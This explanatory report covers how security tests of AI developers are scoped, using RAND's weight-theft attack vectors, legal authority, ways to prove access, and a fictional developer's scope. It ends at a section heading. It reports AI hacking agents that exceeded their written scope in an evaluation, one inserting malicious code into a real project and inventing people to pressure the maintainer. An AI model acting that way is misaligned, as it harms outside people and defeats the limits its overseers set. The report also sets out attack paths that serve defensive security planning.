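# Scope Exclusions and Rules of Engagement in Security Tests of AI Developers

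## What a commissioned security test is and what protecting model weights requires

A commissioned security test is an attack on an organisation's systems that the organisation pays for and authorises. Outside specialists try to break in for a set period, then report what they got into and how. Companies in many industries buy such tests, including the developers of the most capable AI models, who cite the results as evidence that nobody can steal their model weights. The strength of this evidence depends on what the developer let the testers try. Contracts often rule out methods a real thief could use, such as deceiving staff, entering buildings, touching the machines that train and serve models, or attacking the cloud company that hosts them.

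### What the weights are and where copies sit

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns when a developer trains it on data. For a leading model, they fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, describes the economics of stealing them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. He also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but RAND thinks he might be able to infer it from the weights.

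A developer that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse and block it. If someone steals the weights and runs the model on their own machines, the developer loses that monitoring, and the thief can remove the model's built-in guardrails with a little further training. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, describes these consequences in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, makes the same observation about weights that developers publish on purpose. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and redistribute it at scale.

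A stolen copy of a model's weights is a greater loss than unauthorised use of the model, because the developer cannot monitor or cut off someone who has the weights. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* relays a Bloomberg report that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors gained access to Mythos, a restricted model, and gave colleagues access. The group reportedly kept to simple jobs such as making websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them and cut them off.

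The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a leading model as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a top model by 2024, arguably two, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The two statements are consistent if a leak does not count as a theft. Neither rules out thefts that nobody has noticed or admitted.

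The file is rarely in one place. RAND considers five environments in which a developer has to protect a model:

- the cluster that trains it;
- the research machines on which staff fine-tune and study it;
- internal deployment, for the company's own use;
- public serving, where customers send requests through a programming interface;
- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently, for instance in a partner's data centre.

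Testing one environment provides little evidence about the other four. If the serving cluster is well defended but a researcher has left a copy of the weights on a weaker machine, a thief will target that machine instead. This is why RAND's urgent recommendations include centralising all copies on a small number of monitored systems, and why a tester might reasonably start by asking where all the copies are.

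### Penetration tests, red teams and their limits

The two relevant kinds of commissioned test are penetration tests and red-team exercises. A penetration test is a time-limited search for exploitable flaws in a listed set of systems. It normally produces a list of flaws, and the defenders usually know about it. A red-team exercise simulates an attack with a goal, such as reaching the weights, and also tests whether the defenders notice. For example, a penetration tester who finds a flaw in a mail server can report it and move on to the next server, while a red team uses the flaw to try to get further.

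The scope of either test is the systems, sites and people that the testers may target and the techniques they may use. The rules of engagement are the agreed terms on permitted methods, working hours, whom to call when something breaks, how to handle any data the testers come across, and when to stop. An exclusion is anything the client and testers agree to leave out.

"Red-teaming" has a second meaning in AI. It often refers to prompting a model to see whether it will produce something harmful, such as weapons instructions. That tests the model's behaviour. A model could refuse every such request while its weights sat on an unprotected server. "Cybersecurity testing" is also ambiguous. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, reported that a Meta model broke into another company's systems after Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, misconfigured a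 test and mistakenly gave the model internet access. Irregular was evaluating the model, not Meta's own defences. From here on, "red team" always means a team that attacks the developer.

### RAND's yardstick

Judging what a scope leaves out requires a list of what it could have included. Most people in this field use the list in RAND's 2024 study, which sorts 38 attack vectors (ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights) into nine categories.

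| Category | Vectors | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw in software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering, such as tricking an employee out of a password |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a login product |
| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 3 | Finding an extra, less secure copy |
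| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | Distillation: training an imitation on the model's own answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | A side-channel attack, which infers secrets from power use, noise or timing |
| Unauthorised physical access to systems | 7 | Planting a portable device in an office |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with outside code that the developer builds into its own |
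| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Few of these attack vectors are enough on their own to steal the weights. RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps had to follow. An attack path, the full route from outside to a copy of the weights, chains several vectors together, for example deceiving an employee, then using a stolen login, then exploiting a badly configured server. Strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for weak protection against another.

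RAND also defined five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both sets of definitions.

| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
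| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover | SL4 |
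| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The levels are worded cautiously, and quotations should keep that caution. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its class of attacker. SL2 and SL4 systems likely thwart "most" of the relevant operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The top states can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, so even a small chance of success per attempt adds up.

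RAND set a benchmark for each level, listing the concrete measures it estimates are the minimum, including outside testing from SL2 upward. It says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Developers have adopted the levels in their own policies, sometimes loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a footnote in which one developer says its levels follow RAND's security goals and principles rather than its concrete measures. A company can therefore cite "SL2" without having taken every measure on RAND's SL2 list.

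### How RAND built it, and where the experts split

RAND's study relied mainly on interviews with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, including eight senior security staff at leading AI developers. The number of experts is 32 in the methodology chapter, where the group counts add up to that total, but 31 in the conclusion.

RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had carried it out in the real world, if several experts testified to real cases that are not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. Several of the AI-specific vectors made the list for the third reason. RAND then asked the experts to rate how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. After rounds of feedback and workshops, it settled on scores roughly at the centre of expert opinion, discarding claims that contradicted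 known cases. It assigned each defensive measure against a vector to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector, and the experts later made adjustments.

The scores assume a victim with ordinary defences, equivalent to SL1, unless the attack targets a specific safeguard. They therefore don't show how well a developer's stronger defences work, which is what a security test is meant to measure.

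The experts mostly agreed about digital break-ins, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence, and nontrivial access to data or networks. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks. For AI-specific vectors, they agreed mainly that the answer is unknown. They agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Their views on what SL4 and SL5 require ranged from the view that SL3 measures are enough against every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

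Contracts for security tests commonly forbid testers from entering buildings or deceiving staff. Expert opinion is a poor substitute for testing these physical and human routes, so if the testers did not try to enter the data centre, someone reading their report cannot simply look up how hard it would have been.

### Later versions

RAND's 2024 list of attack vectors for model weights is still current. A revision in June 2024 added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and made one addition to the appendix that describes the vectors. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a companion list of 44 vectors in nine categories for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, which can leak in a conversation. They present it as an extension of the 2024 framework and rename the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, where W stands for weights. Anyone citing "RAND's attack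 vectors" should now specify which list they mean.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) builds on RAND's top security level. It is a first draft, written for a task force that includes security engineers from the leading developers. RAND focused on confidentiality, meaning keeping the weights from being copied. The draft adds integrity (nobody has tampered with the model) and availability (it keeps running). It also treats a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider, though version 0.1 has no measures specific to that threat. These additions widen what a future test might have to cover but do not change RAND's 38 attack vectors.

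### Two kinds of exclusion

With the yardstick in hand, it is possible to separate two things that people lump together as "out of scope".

A technique exclusion bars testers from using a certain kind of attack or touching a certain kind of target. For example, a developer might forbid testers to send phishing emails, which trick staff into giving up their logins, but criminals will still send them. In the 2026 study of algorithmic insights, experts rated social engineering, including phishing, as feasible even for amateurs (OC1).

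A threat-actor exclusion is a kind of attacker that the developer's security promise does not cover. A developer that promises SL2, for example, has made no claim about its own employees, because RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders. RAND adds that insiders are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Nevo explained why to Rodriguez and Harris with an example. Suppose 50 employees can read the full weights, and the chief executive is 98% sure of each one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak.

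A developer that excludes a threat actor, such as insiders, from its security promise is promising less. That may be too little, but a test that ignores insiders is consistent with it. Excluding a technique from the test removes some of the evidence that the developer can keep its promise, without narrowing the promise itself.

Developers can justify excluding a technique from a test by saying that only a foreign intelligence service would use it. RAND identified eight vectors that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. For a developer that promises SL3, this justification is valid only for those eight, not for the other 30.

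A claim such as "independent experts tested our security and did not obtain the weights" could mean, for example, that one team found no way in from the internet in six weeks, or that a crime syndicate would probably fail, which would take far more evidence to support. Successful attacks can also be over-interpreted. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI had reached OpenAI's private code as part of security testing. That finding is serious, but access to the code does not by itself show that the researchers could have reached the weights. Whoever scopes a test or reads its results has to work out which claim about the weights it supports.

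## Agreeing the scope and the rules of engagement

A developer and its testers agree the scope before any attack begins and record it in documents that both sides sign. Anyone judging the test later should ask for those documents, because the final report may describe what the testers did without explaining why they left something untested.

Most of the usual procedure comes from two guides. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) sets out the US government's version, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as SP 800-115. Some of its advice is dated, such as a yearly search for forgotten modems, but GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a template for US agencies ordering penetration tests, still lists it as a reference. Working testers wrote the other guide, the Penetration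 Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which covers planning in its chapter *Pre-engagement Interactions*. Neither guide covers model weights, so developers have to adapt both.

CHECK, a testing scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), serves government departments, public bodies and critical national infrastructure, according to NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*. A private AI developer will usually fall outside those groups but can adopt the scheme's rules.

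PTES recommends discussing the scope and the rules of engagement in separate meetings. Scarfone and colleagues point out that the rules of engagement also authorise acts that company policy normally forbids, such as breaking into a server.

### Goal, targets and techniques

Agreeing the scope starts with the goal. Under PTES, every test should aim at something that would seriously hurt the business, with legal or regulatory compliance as a secondary aim. For an AI developer, a suitable goal is "take a copy of our main model's weights out of the company without the defenders noticing". If the goal is only to "assess the external network", the testers can fulfil the contract without trying to reach the weights.

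Next, the two sides list the targets. Scarfone and colleagues recommend identifying permitted systems by network address, and forbidden ones by address and preferably name as well. Their example of a forbidden system is a payroll database that the company considers too important to risk. For a test about model weights, the list should start with every copy of the weights. It should then add the systems that lead to each copy, such as the login service, staff laptops and the tools that build and deploy software.

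The scope also needs to name the owner of each target. Clients sometimes want the testers to find the network themselves, as an attacker would. PTES calls this ideal but warns that testers could break into a machine and then learn that it belongs to a hospital. It advises checking who owns even basic systems, such as the mail server, the firewall and the hardware that hosts the website, because companies often pay others to run them.

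The client and testers then agree on techniques. Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to be specific. If testers may crack passwords, for example, it should say how they will get the scrambled passwords. It should also state prohibitions unambiguously. For a physical test, PTES's questionnaire covers whether testers may pick locks and whether guards carry weapons or may use force. For tests that deceive staff, the client should approve each cover story in writing.

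Excluding some techniques barely weakens a test of weight protection. For example, overloading a server until it crashes does not copy anything, and PTES says that a client worried only about confidentiality may not need that kind of test.

### Written authority from every owner

A client can only authorise attacks on systems it controls. Scarfone and colleagues say that if someone else owns part of a network, that owner usually has to consent in writing too, and the same applies to machines that several organisations share. Cloud companies often have their own procedures for this. PTES also tells testers to check the law in each country where a target is located, since they may be held personally responsible for breaking it.

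The client then signs a permission-to-test document before any testing starts. For physical tests, the NIST template adds a signed form with contact details that testers can show to guards or police. The form helps only if the person who signed it had authority over the building.

Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, two testers from the American security firm Coalfire, entered the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa, just after midnight on 11 September 2019 and set off an alarm. The state's court system, the Iowa Judicial Branch, had hired their firm. De Mercurio and Wynn write in their Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County (2026) that six officers checked their authorisation and told them they were free to go. The county sheriff then arrived and took them to jail.

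The court system said it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records, not to force entry into a building, but the contract suggested otherwise. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the $75,000 agreement provided for a "physical penetration test" and named the Adel courthouse, and that the court administration's head of information technology had signed it.

The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) summarises a hearing that the state legislature held a few weeks later. The contract allowed lockpicking. It required the court system's approval for tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and officials knew of no request for that approval. De Mercurio and Wynn say the client specifically asked for covert entry after hours. Coalfire had drafted the contract, and no lawyer for the court system had reviewed it. The contract excluded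 certain areas of the court system's own building but none in the county courthouses.

The bigger problem was who had authority over the courthouse. Other county offices also used the building, the sheriff was responsible for its security, and nobody had told the county about the test. Court officials said they had told Coalfire during an earlier job in 2015 that they did not control the courthouses, but might not have repeated it in 2019. The Associated Press (2019) reported that October that an outside law firm had found the contract ambiguous. The firm thought the court system could probably manage security in its own areas of a courthouse, such as courtrooms and judges' chambers, but could not say whether that authority extended further.

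The sheriff had filed complaints of burglary, a felony, and possession of burglary tools. The charges had been reduced to trespass by the time Dark Reading published *Coalfire CEO Wants Criminal Charges Against His Employees Dropped*, and Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) reported that the criminal case had ended. The testers sued the county and the sheriff. Their lawyer announced in Diaz (2026), *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, that they had agreed to drop the suit in return for $600,000. The testers say this confirms that their work was authorised. The settlement supports their complaint about the arrest, but it is not a ruling and does not establish that a state court system can authorise a break-in at a county building.

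The arrests resulted from a failure to get permission. Iowa's Supreme Court responded by permanently banning physical break-ins and after-hours entry in courthouse tests.

A developer that rents space in a data centre is in much the same position as the Iowa courts. It controls its own machines, but another company owns the building and employs the guards. If that company has not agreed to a physical test, the developer's letter may not keep the testers out of jail.

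### Hours, contacts and who knows

Clients often want testing done at night or at weekends, when an outage would cause less disruption. This is reasonable, but real attackers can choose their own hours. A test confined to office hours could also miss the best time to attack if the security team is smaller at night.

PTES recommends an emergency contact list that includes every tester, their manager, two technical contacts at the client, two at each target organisation and one senior manager at the client. Each person should be reachable at any hour in two ways. The client and the target organisation can be different, as they were in Iowa. Under NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard*, one team leader is accountable for the test and stays contactable throughout.

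The two sides also have to decide which defenders know about the test. Scarfone and colleagues warn that administrators who know a test is coming sometimes tighten settings and loosen them afterwards. If nobody knows, the response team may alert all of management or report a break-in to outside authorities. The usual compromise is to tell only a few people, who can step in when the defenders raise an alarm.

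The NIST guide lets administrators configure their alarms to ignore the testers' addresses when this suits the purpose of the test. That may be sensible when testers are looking for software flaws, but such a test cannot show whether the defenders would notice a thief. To measure detection, testers should log the time of each step so that the client can compare it with the time of each alarm.

### When to stop

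The NIST template calls for criteria for stopping the test and a process for restarting it. A test might stop because a service fails, because testers stray onto a system outside the agreed scope, or because they find signs of a real intruder. In the last case, Scarfone and colleagues recommend leaving the affected systems alone until the client has dealt with the incident. Testers who want to depart from the agreed rules need permission, normally in writing, from whoever signed them.

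Pauses use up testing time. PTES suggests adding 20% to the estimated time to allow for interruptions. A good final report states how many days the testers lost, since a six-week test with a two-week pause includes only four weeks of testing.

A stop condition can also act as an unlisted exclusion. If the rules require testers to halt as soon as they reach any machine that can read the weights, the test ends just before the most important step, and the report cannot show whether the remaining defences would have stopped a thief. A better rule lets the testers prove that they can read the weights file and try to get a substitute file out of the company.

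### Proving access without copying the weights

Testers should not normally take the real weights. A copy on a testing firm's server would be a new target, perhaps with weaker protection than the original. PTES raises the same concern about medical records and compares the solution to proving that you opened a bank vault without taking the money. For example, testers can photograph the file listing and permissions without opening the files.

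A screenshot is fairly weak proof of access to weights, because permission to see a file's name does not always include permission to read the file. Testers and developers have several better options.

A marker file is a small file containing a secret random string. The developer puts it beside the weights with the same permissions and encryption, and a tester who reports the string must have read the file. If the marker has looser permissions than the weights, reading it doesn't show that the tester could have read the weights, so someone should compare the permissions before the test.

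The developer can also test access with the real weights file. Once a tester claims to have access, a contact at the developer picks a random position in the weights and asks for the next 32 bytes. If the answer is right, the tester does have access, and 32 bytes are no use to a thief. This method avoids mismatched permissions, but the rules must allow the tester to read those bytes from the real weights.

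Testers can use a dummy weight file to check whether a thief could get the whole file out, which neither of the previous methods tests. The dummy has the size and format of the real weights but contains random numbers, and the testers try to send it to storage that the developer controls. Its size matters because a longer transfer gives defenders more time to notice. A 2-terabyte file (16 trillion bits) takes about 4.4 hours to send at one gigabit per second and about 44 hours at a tenth of that speed. A 10-megabyte dummy would take under a tenth of a second at the faster speed, so it would barely test the developer's alarms for large transfers.

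The dummy file should sit where the real weights sit, behind the same controls. If it is in a staging environment (a copy of the production system built for testing), the test shows only how well that copy is protected. The security team should not know which file is fake, because it may then ignore the alarm.

Testers still collect other sensitive material, including network diagrams and lists of unfixed flaws, which Scarfone and colleagues describe as a roadmap for an attacker. They recommend encrypting it, limiting who can see it and agreeing when to destroy it. Some clients bar outside testers from keeping any of it after the final report.

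### Why developers exclude things

A developer can have good or bad reasons for excluding something from a test. The documents should show the reason and whether it applies to everything the developer excluded.

| Reason | What the documents should contain | When to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| No legal authority | The owner's name, with its refusal or its testing policy | The developer owns the system, or never asked the owner |
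| Danger to people or service | The specific harm, and why a safer method would not do | The ban also covers harmless steps, such as listing files |
| Cost | The number of tester-days and a price for the omitted work | The omitted work is cheap compared with the rest |
| No staff consent | Whom the developer consulted and what they objected to | One offensive cover story led to a ban on all deception |
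| Wish for a clean report | Usually nothing | The exclusion has no stated reason, came late, or covers a system that failed an earlier test |

Danger is the easiest reason for an exclusion to overuse, because any intrusive test carries some risk. Scarfone and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by testing off-hours or on a duplicate system, though they warn that duplicates usually differ from the original and can hide flaws. The risk section of the rules of engagement should state whether the developer considered these options, because readers can't tell from the phrase "operational risk" alone.

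Exclusions made to save money should be judged by how much they weaken the test. Testing a sample from a thousand identically configured machines may be nearly as good as testing them all. Leaving out the one research server that holds a spare copy of the model weights is much worse, even if it saves the same amount. A low price can also narrow a test without any formal exclusion, because underpaid testers have a reason to do less than a complete job. PTES gives the example of a firm that charges $1,000 per network address for a hundred addresses and then accepts $1,000 for a single complicated application.

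Staff consent is a real concern. A test that singles people out can embarrass them, and PTES notes that European privacy law can affect how testers may deceive staff. These concerns usually justify limits on whom testers target and what stories they tell, but they are a weaker argument for forbidding all deception.

A developer that wanted a clean report won't say so in writing, so the best evidence is often in the drafts of the scope. If the testing firm proposed to include a system and the client removed it without giving a reason, it's fair to be suspicious, though the client may not have written the reason down. The testing firm may not object. PTES tells testers, correctly, that existing customers are their best source of future work, which gives them a reason to accept a scope that makes the client look good.

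### When the testers are AI agents

A testing firm can also give some of the work to AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out many steps on its own. Writing the limits into an agent's instructions gives much less protection than giving them to human testers, who know why the limits exist and can go to jail for ignoring them.

An example of this occurred in an evaluation that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began on 25 July 2026. The incident is relevant because the agents had a written scope, but it is not evidence about how well any developer protects its weights, since AISI was measuring how well models can hack. According to OpenAI (2026), which supplied one of the models, the prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that the agents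 could download tools.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

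AISI had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led an agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Its general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

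A separate case involved Irregular, the evaluation firm whose misconfigured test let a Meta model break into another company. OpenAI reports that Irregular told models they had no internet access when a configuration error had given them access. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. Better instructions would not have helped much, since the model appears to have mistaken the real website for the fictional target.

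The limits therefore have to be technical as well as written. A firewall can block every connection except those to listed targets, and the agents' logins can be restricted to those targets. Someone with the power to stop the test should also watch it live. AISI drew a similar conclusion and is building tighter network controls and live monitoring for its own evaluations. These controls make the test somewhat less realistic, because a human attacker can download any tool, but a firm can partly compensate by supplying approved tools in advance. For each prohibition, the rules of engagement should name the control that enforces it and the person who checked that it works.

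### A one-page scope for a fictional developer

Tarnbrook is a fictional AI developer with 400 staff. It rents its computing power from one cloud provider and says publicly that it protects its weights to SL3, the RAND level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Its main model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Real copies are stored in the live training cluster, the live serving cluster and a research storage system. Tarnbrook and an outside firm agree the following scope.

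| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Goal | Starting from the internet, gain access to the main model's weights and get a dummy copy out unnoticed |
| Effort | Four testers for six weeks, at any hour |
| In scope | Office network, staff laptops, login system, code and build systems, research storage, staging environment |
| Exclusion 1 | No deceiving staff by email, phone or in person. Reason: staff have not consented |
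| Exclusion 2 | No entry to offices or data centres. Reason: no legal authority |
| Exclusion 3 | No contact with the live training or serving clusters. Reason: danger to service |
| Exclusion 4 | No attacks on the cloud provider's own infrastructure. Reason: no legal authority |
| Access given to testers | None |
| Proof | A marker file in research storage; a 2-terabyte dummy weight file in the staging environment |
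| Who knows | The head of security, the head of infrastructure and the company's lawyer |
| Stop if | A live service fails, testers touch an unlisted system, or anyone finds a real intruder |
| Data | Testers take no real weights, encrypt their notes, and delete them 30 days after the report |
| Signed by | Tarnbrook's head of security and the leader of the test team |

The terms are clear, and a real developer could sign similar ones in good faith, but the reasons for them are not equally strong. Tarnbrook does not own the cloud provider's infrastructure, so excluding it makes sense unless the provider agrees to more. The ban on entering buildings is too broad for its stated reason. Tarnbrook cannot authorise a break-in at the provider's data centre, but it could ask its office landlord for permission, and nothing in the scope suggests that it did. The scope also does not record whether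 anyone asked the staff about deception or only assumed that they would object.

The exclusions also narrow the goal. The testers may not touch two of the three systems that hold real weights, so they could reach a real copy only in research storage. The dummy file is in the staging environment, so getting it out unnoticed would not show that anyone could do the same from a live cluster.

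## Leaving out social engineering and physical entry

Tarnbrook's first two exclusions bar its testers from deceiving staff or entering buildings. Read broadly, they remove 13 of the 38 attack vectors on RAND's list: social engineering, all seven kinds of physical access and all five kinds of human intelligence. That count is a poor measure of how much the test loses. Two of the physical vectors are an armed break-in and a military takeover, which no developer would let testers stage. But a thief may need only one of the other 11 to get started, and testers who aren't allowed to use it may never find out what the thief could do next.

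### What the two exclusions cover

Social engineering covers more than phishing emails. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study by the American telecoms company Verizon, has a separate category for pretexting, in which the attacker wins the victim's trust with an invented story, often over the phone.

| Act | What the attacker does | Defences that go untested |
|---|---|---|
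| Phishing | Sends staff a fake login page or a harmful file | Mail filters, login keys, staff who report the message |
| Help-desk impersonation | Phones support as an employee who has lost a phone or key | Identity checks before a reset |
| Device theft | Takes a laptop or phone from a bag, car or home | Disk encryption, screen locks, remote cut-off |
| Office entry | Follows staff through a door or poses as a contractor | Badges, guards, visitor checks |
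| Planted hardware | Leaves a small device on the network or swaps a cable | Locked network sockets, sweeps for unknown devices |
| Recruitment or coercion | Bribes or threatens an employee, or gets an accomplice hired | Vetting, narrow permissions, second approvals, monitoring |

Hardware that an attacker plants can be cheap. RAND gives the example of a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker control a computer remotely.

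Two short clauses rarely cover these six acts clearly. Tarnbrook bans deception "by email, phone or in person", which leaves it unclear whether text messages and chat apps are included. Its ban on entering offices and data centres does not cover a laptop in a café. Bribery involves neither deception nor entry, yet no sensible tester would assume the contract allows it. A better scope lists each act as allowed or banned.

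Some targets are off limits whatever the contract says, because they belong to the staff. RAND describes how the break-in at LastPass, a password-storage company, began on an employee's personal computer, through a media software flaw that the maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

### One path from a phone call to the weights

Suppose a criminal group wants Tarnbrook's weights, and Tarnbrook requires a second employee to approve any access to research storage. The group could proceed as follows.

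| Step | What the attacker does | What Tarnbrook's test exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds a researcher's name, manager and job on public websites | Allowed, but of little use without step 2 |
| 2 | Phones the help desk as the researcher, claims to have lost the login key and asks for a reset | Nothing |
| 3 | Registers a new key and logs in from an unfamiliar laptop | Nothing, unless testers get a login some other way |
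| 4 | Searches internal tools for stored passwords and excessive permissions | Only if testers break in through a technical flaw |
| 5 | Requests access to research storage, and a colleague approves it | Whether the software enforces approval, but not whether the colleague would refuse |
| 6 | Reads the weights | Only if testers get this far by another route |
| 7 | Sends the file out of the company | Only with the dummy file in the staging environment |

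The contract forbids step 2 and any attempt to fool the colleague in step 5. Everything else is in scope. But Tarnbrook gives its testers no access, so they have to find a flaw in an internet-facing system. If they find none in six weeks, they never attempt steps 3 to 7, and they will still truthfully report that they did not reach the weights.

The test also leaves out some of the best chances to catch the thief. The real researcher may notice that her key has stopped working, or the help-desk worker may have second thoughts an hour later and tell someone.

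Real attackers use social engineering. According to RAND, the attacker who broke into Uber in 2022 talked his way past its login app, then used the stolen login to reach the control panel of a security product and run code on more machines. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly report by Google's incident-response business, describes a criminal group, UNC3944, whose members phone help desks, pretend to be employees and ask for new passwords or changes to the login checks.

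### The case for excluding them

A realistic lure has to exploit something that staff care about. One phishing email that Mandiant investigated carried a document about employee rewards and benefits. If Tarnbrook sent the same email, some of its staff would briefly believe they were getting a bonus, then learn that their employer had tricked them. They might worry about their jobs. They might also trust the security team less, and so be slower to report a real attack.

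These tests also raise legal problems. A phishing test that records who clicked creates personal data about named employees, and in some countries the employer may have to consult staff representatives first. Testers who search a bag or ring a private phone intrude on things the employer does not control.

Physical tests can injure people, because a guard who meets a stranger in a server room at night cannot know that the stranger is harmless. Testers can also be jailed even when they carry authorisation, as Coalfire's were in Iowa.

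The most persuasive argument for leaving out social engineering is that paying testers to show that someone will click on a phishing message seems wasteful. If each of Tarnbrook's 400 employees had a 1% chance of falling for a given message, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would fall for it is 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98%. RAND's advice for SL3 supports this argument, since the defender must assume that attackers have unexpected access because they are insiders, know unpublished flaws or have studied the system longer than its developers have. On this view, Tarnbrook's four testers should start inside the network and spend all six weeks on what an intruder could do next.

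This is a good reason not to spend much of the budget on mass phishing emails, but it doesn't justify leaving people out of the test altogether.

### Why a click is not the end of the matter

The 98% figure is the chance that at least one of those 400 people falls for the message, but most of them can't reach the weights. If 20 of them can, the chance that at least one of the 20 falls for it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If the attacker tries ten times and nobody grows more suspicious, that chance rises to about 87%. But people sometimes do grow suspicious, and a single report after the first round could warn the other 19. How quickly staff report a message may therefore matter more than how many click, and testers can't measure that speed without sending one.

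A click doesn't necessarily give the attacker a login, either. Many companies ask for a password and a short code from the employee's phone. A fake login page can defeat this by passing both to the real site within seconds, and RAND found criminals charging $400 a month for a service that gets past such checks. A hardware security key prevents this attack. The employee's browser gives the key the address of the site it is visiting, and the key's reply is valid only for that address. A reply made for a fake site fails at the real one, so the attacker can't log in even if the employee clicks the link and types the password.

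RAND includes these keys in its SL2 benchmark. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a requirement, as of May 2025, that any employee who needs access to the company's model weights use one. A company can buy keys for everyone and still have an old application that accepts codes, or an executive with an exemption. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do. Testers can find some of these gaps without deceiving anyone by reading the login settings. A phishing trial may reveal gaps that the settings don't show.

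Attackers can also get around keys. Mandiant found that in a campaign through the first half of 2025, callers persuaded staff to authorise a doctored version of a legitimate business application. A key doesn't prevent this, because the employee is logged in to the real site and grants the access herself. In *M-Trends 2026*, his summary of the same findings, Kutscher (2026) adds that attackers collect session cookies and long-lived tokens, small pieces of data that prove someone has already logged in.

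The help desk is another way round the key, since it has to help staff who lose theirs. The defence is partly a written rule, such as calling the employee's manager before any reset, and partly a person's willingness to refuse a plausible and increasingly upset caller. The full edition of the breach study, Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), argues that this takes different training from the usual advice about suspicious emails, because people whose job is to help have to learn when to refuse. A tester can read the rule without phoning anyone, but that won't show whether staff follow it at the end of a long shift.

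Two-person approval also depends on both software and judgement. Anthropic requires an employee who wants access to the weights to give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the access then expires. Testers can check on their own that nobody can approve their own request. But the second person is there to stop an impostor, and if that person approves every request, the control only slows a thief down. The obvious test is to submit some requests with weak reasons and count how many are approved. That means deceiving the approver, so a blanket ban on deceiving staff prevents the developer from testing one of the last safeguards before the weights.

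The argument about money also fails for physical entry, because no calculation like the 98% one shows that an intruder will always get into an office. A locked door or an alert receptionist may well stop one. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes penetration testing of physical access and tests of insider threats.

### How often real intrusions start this way

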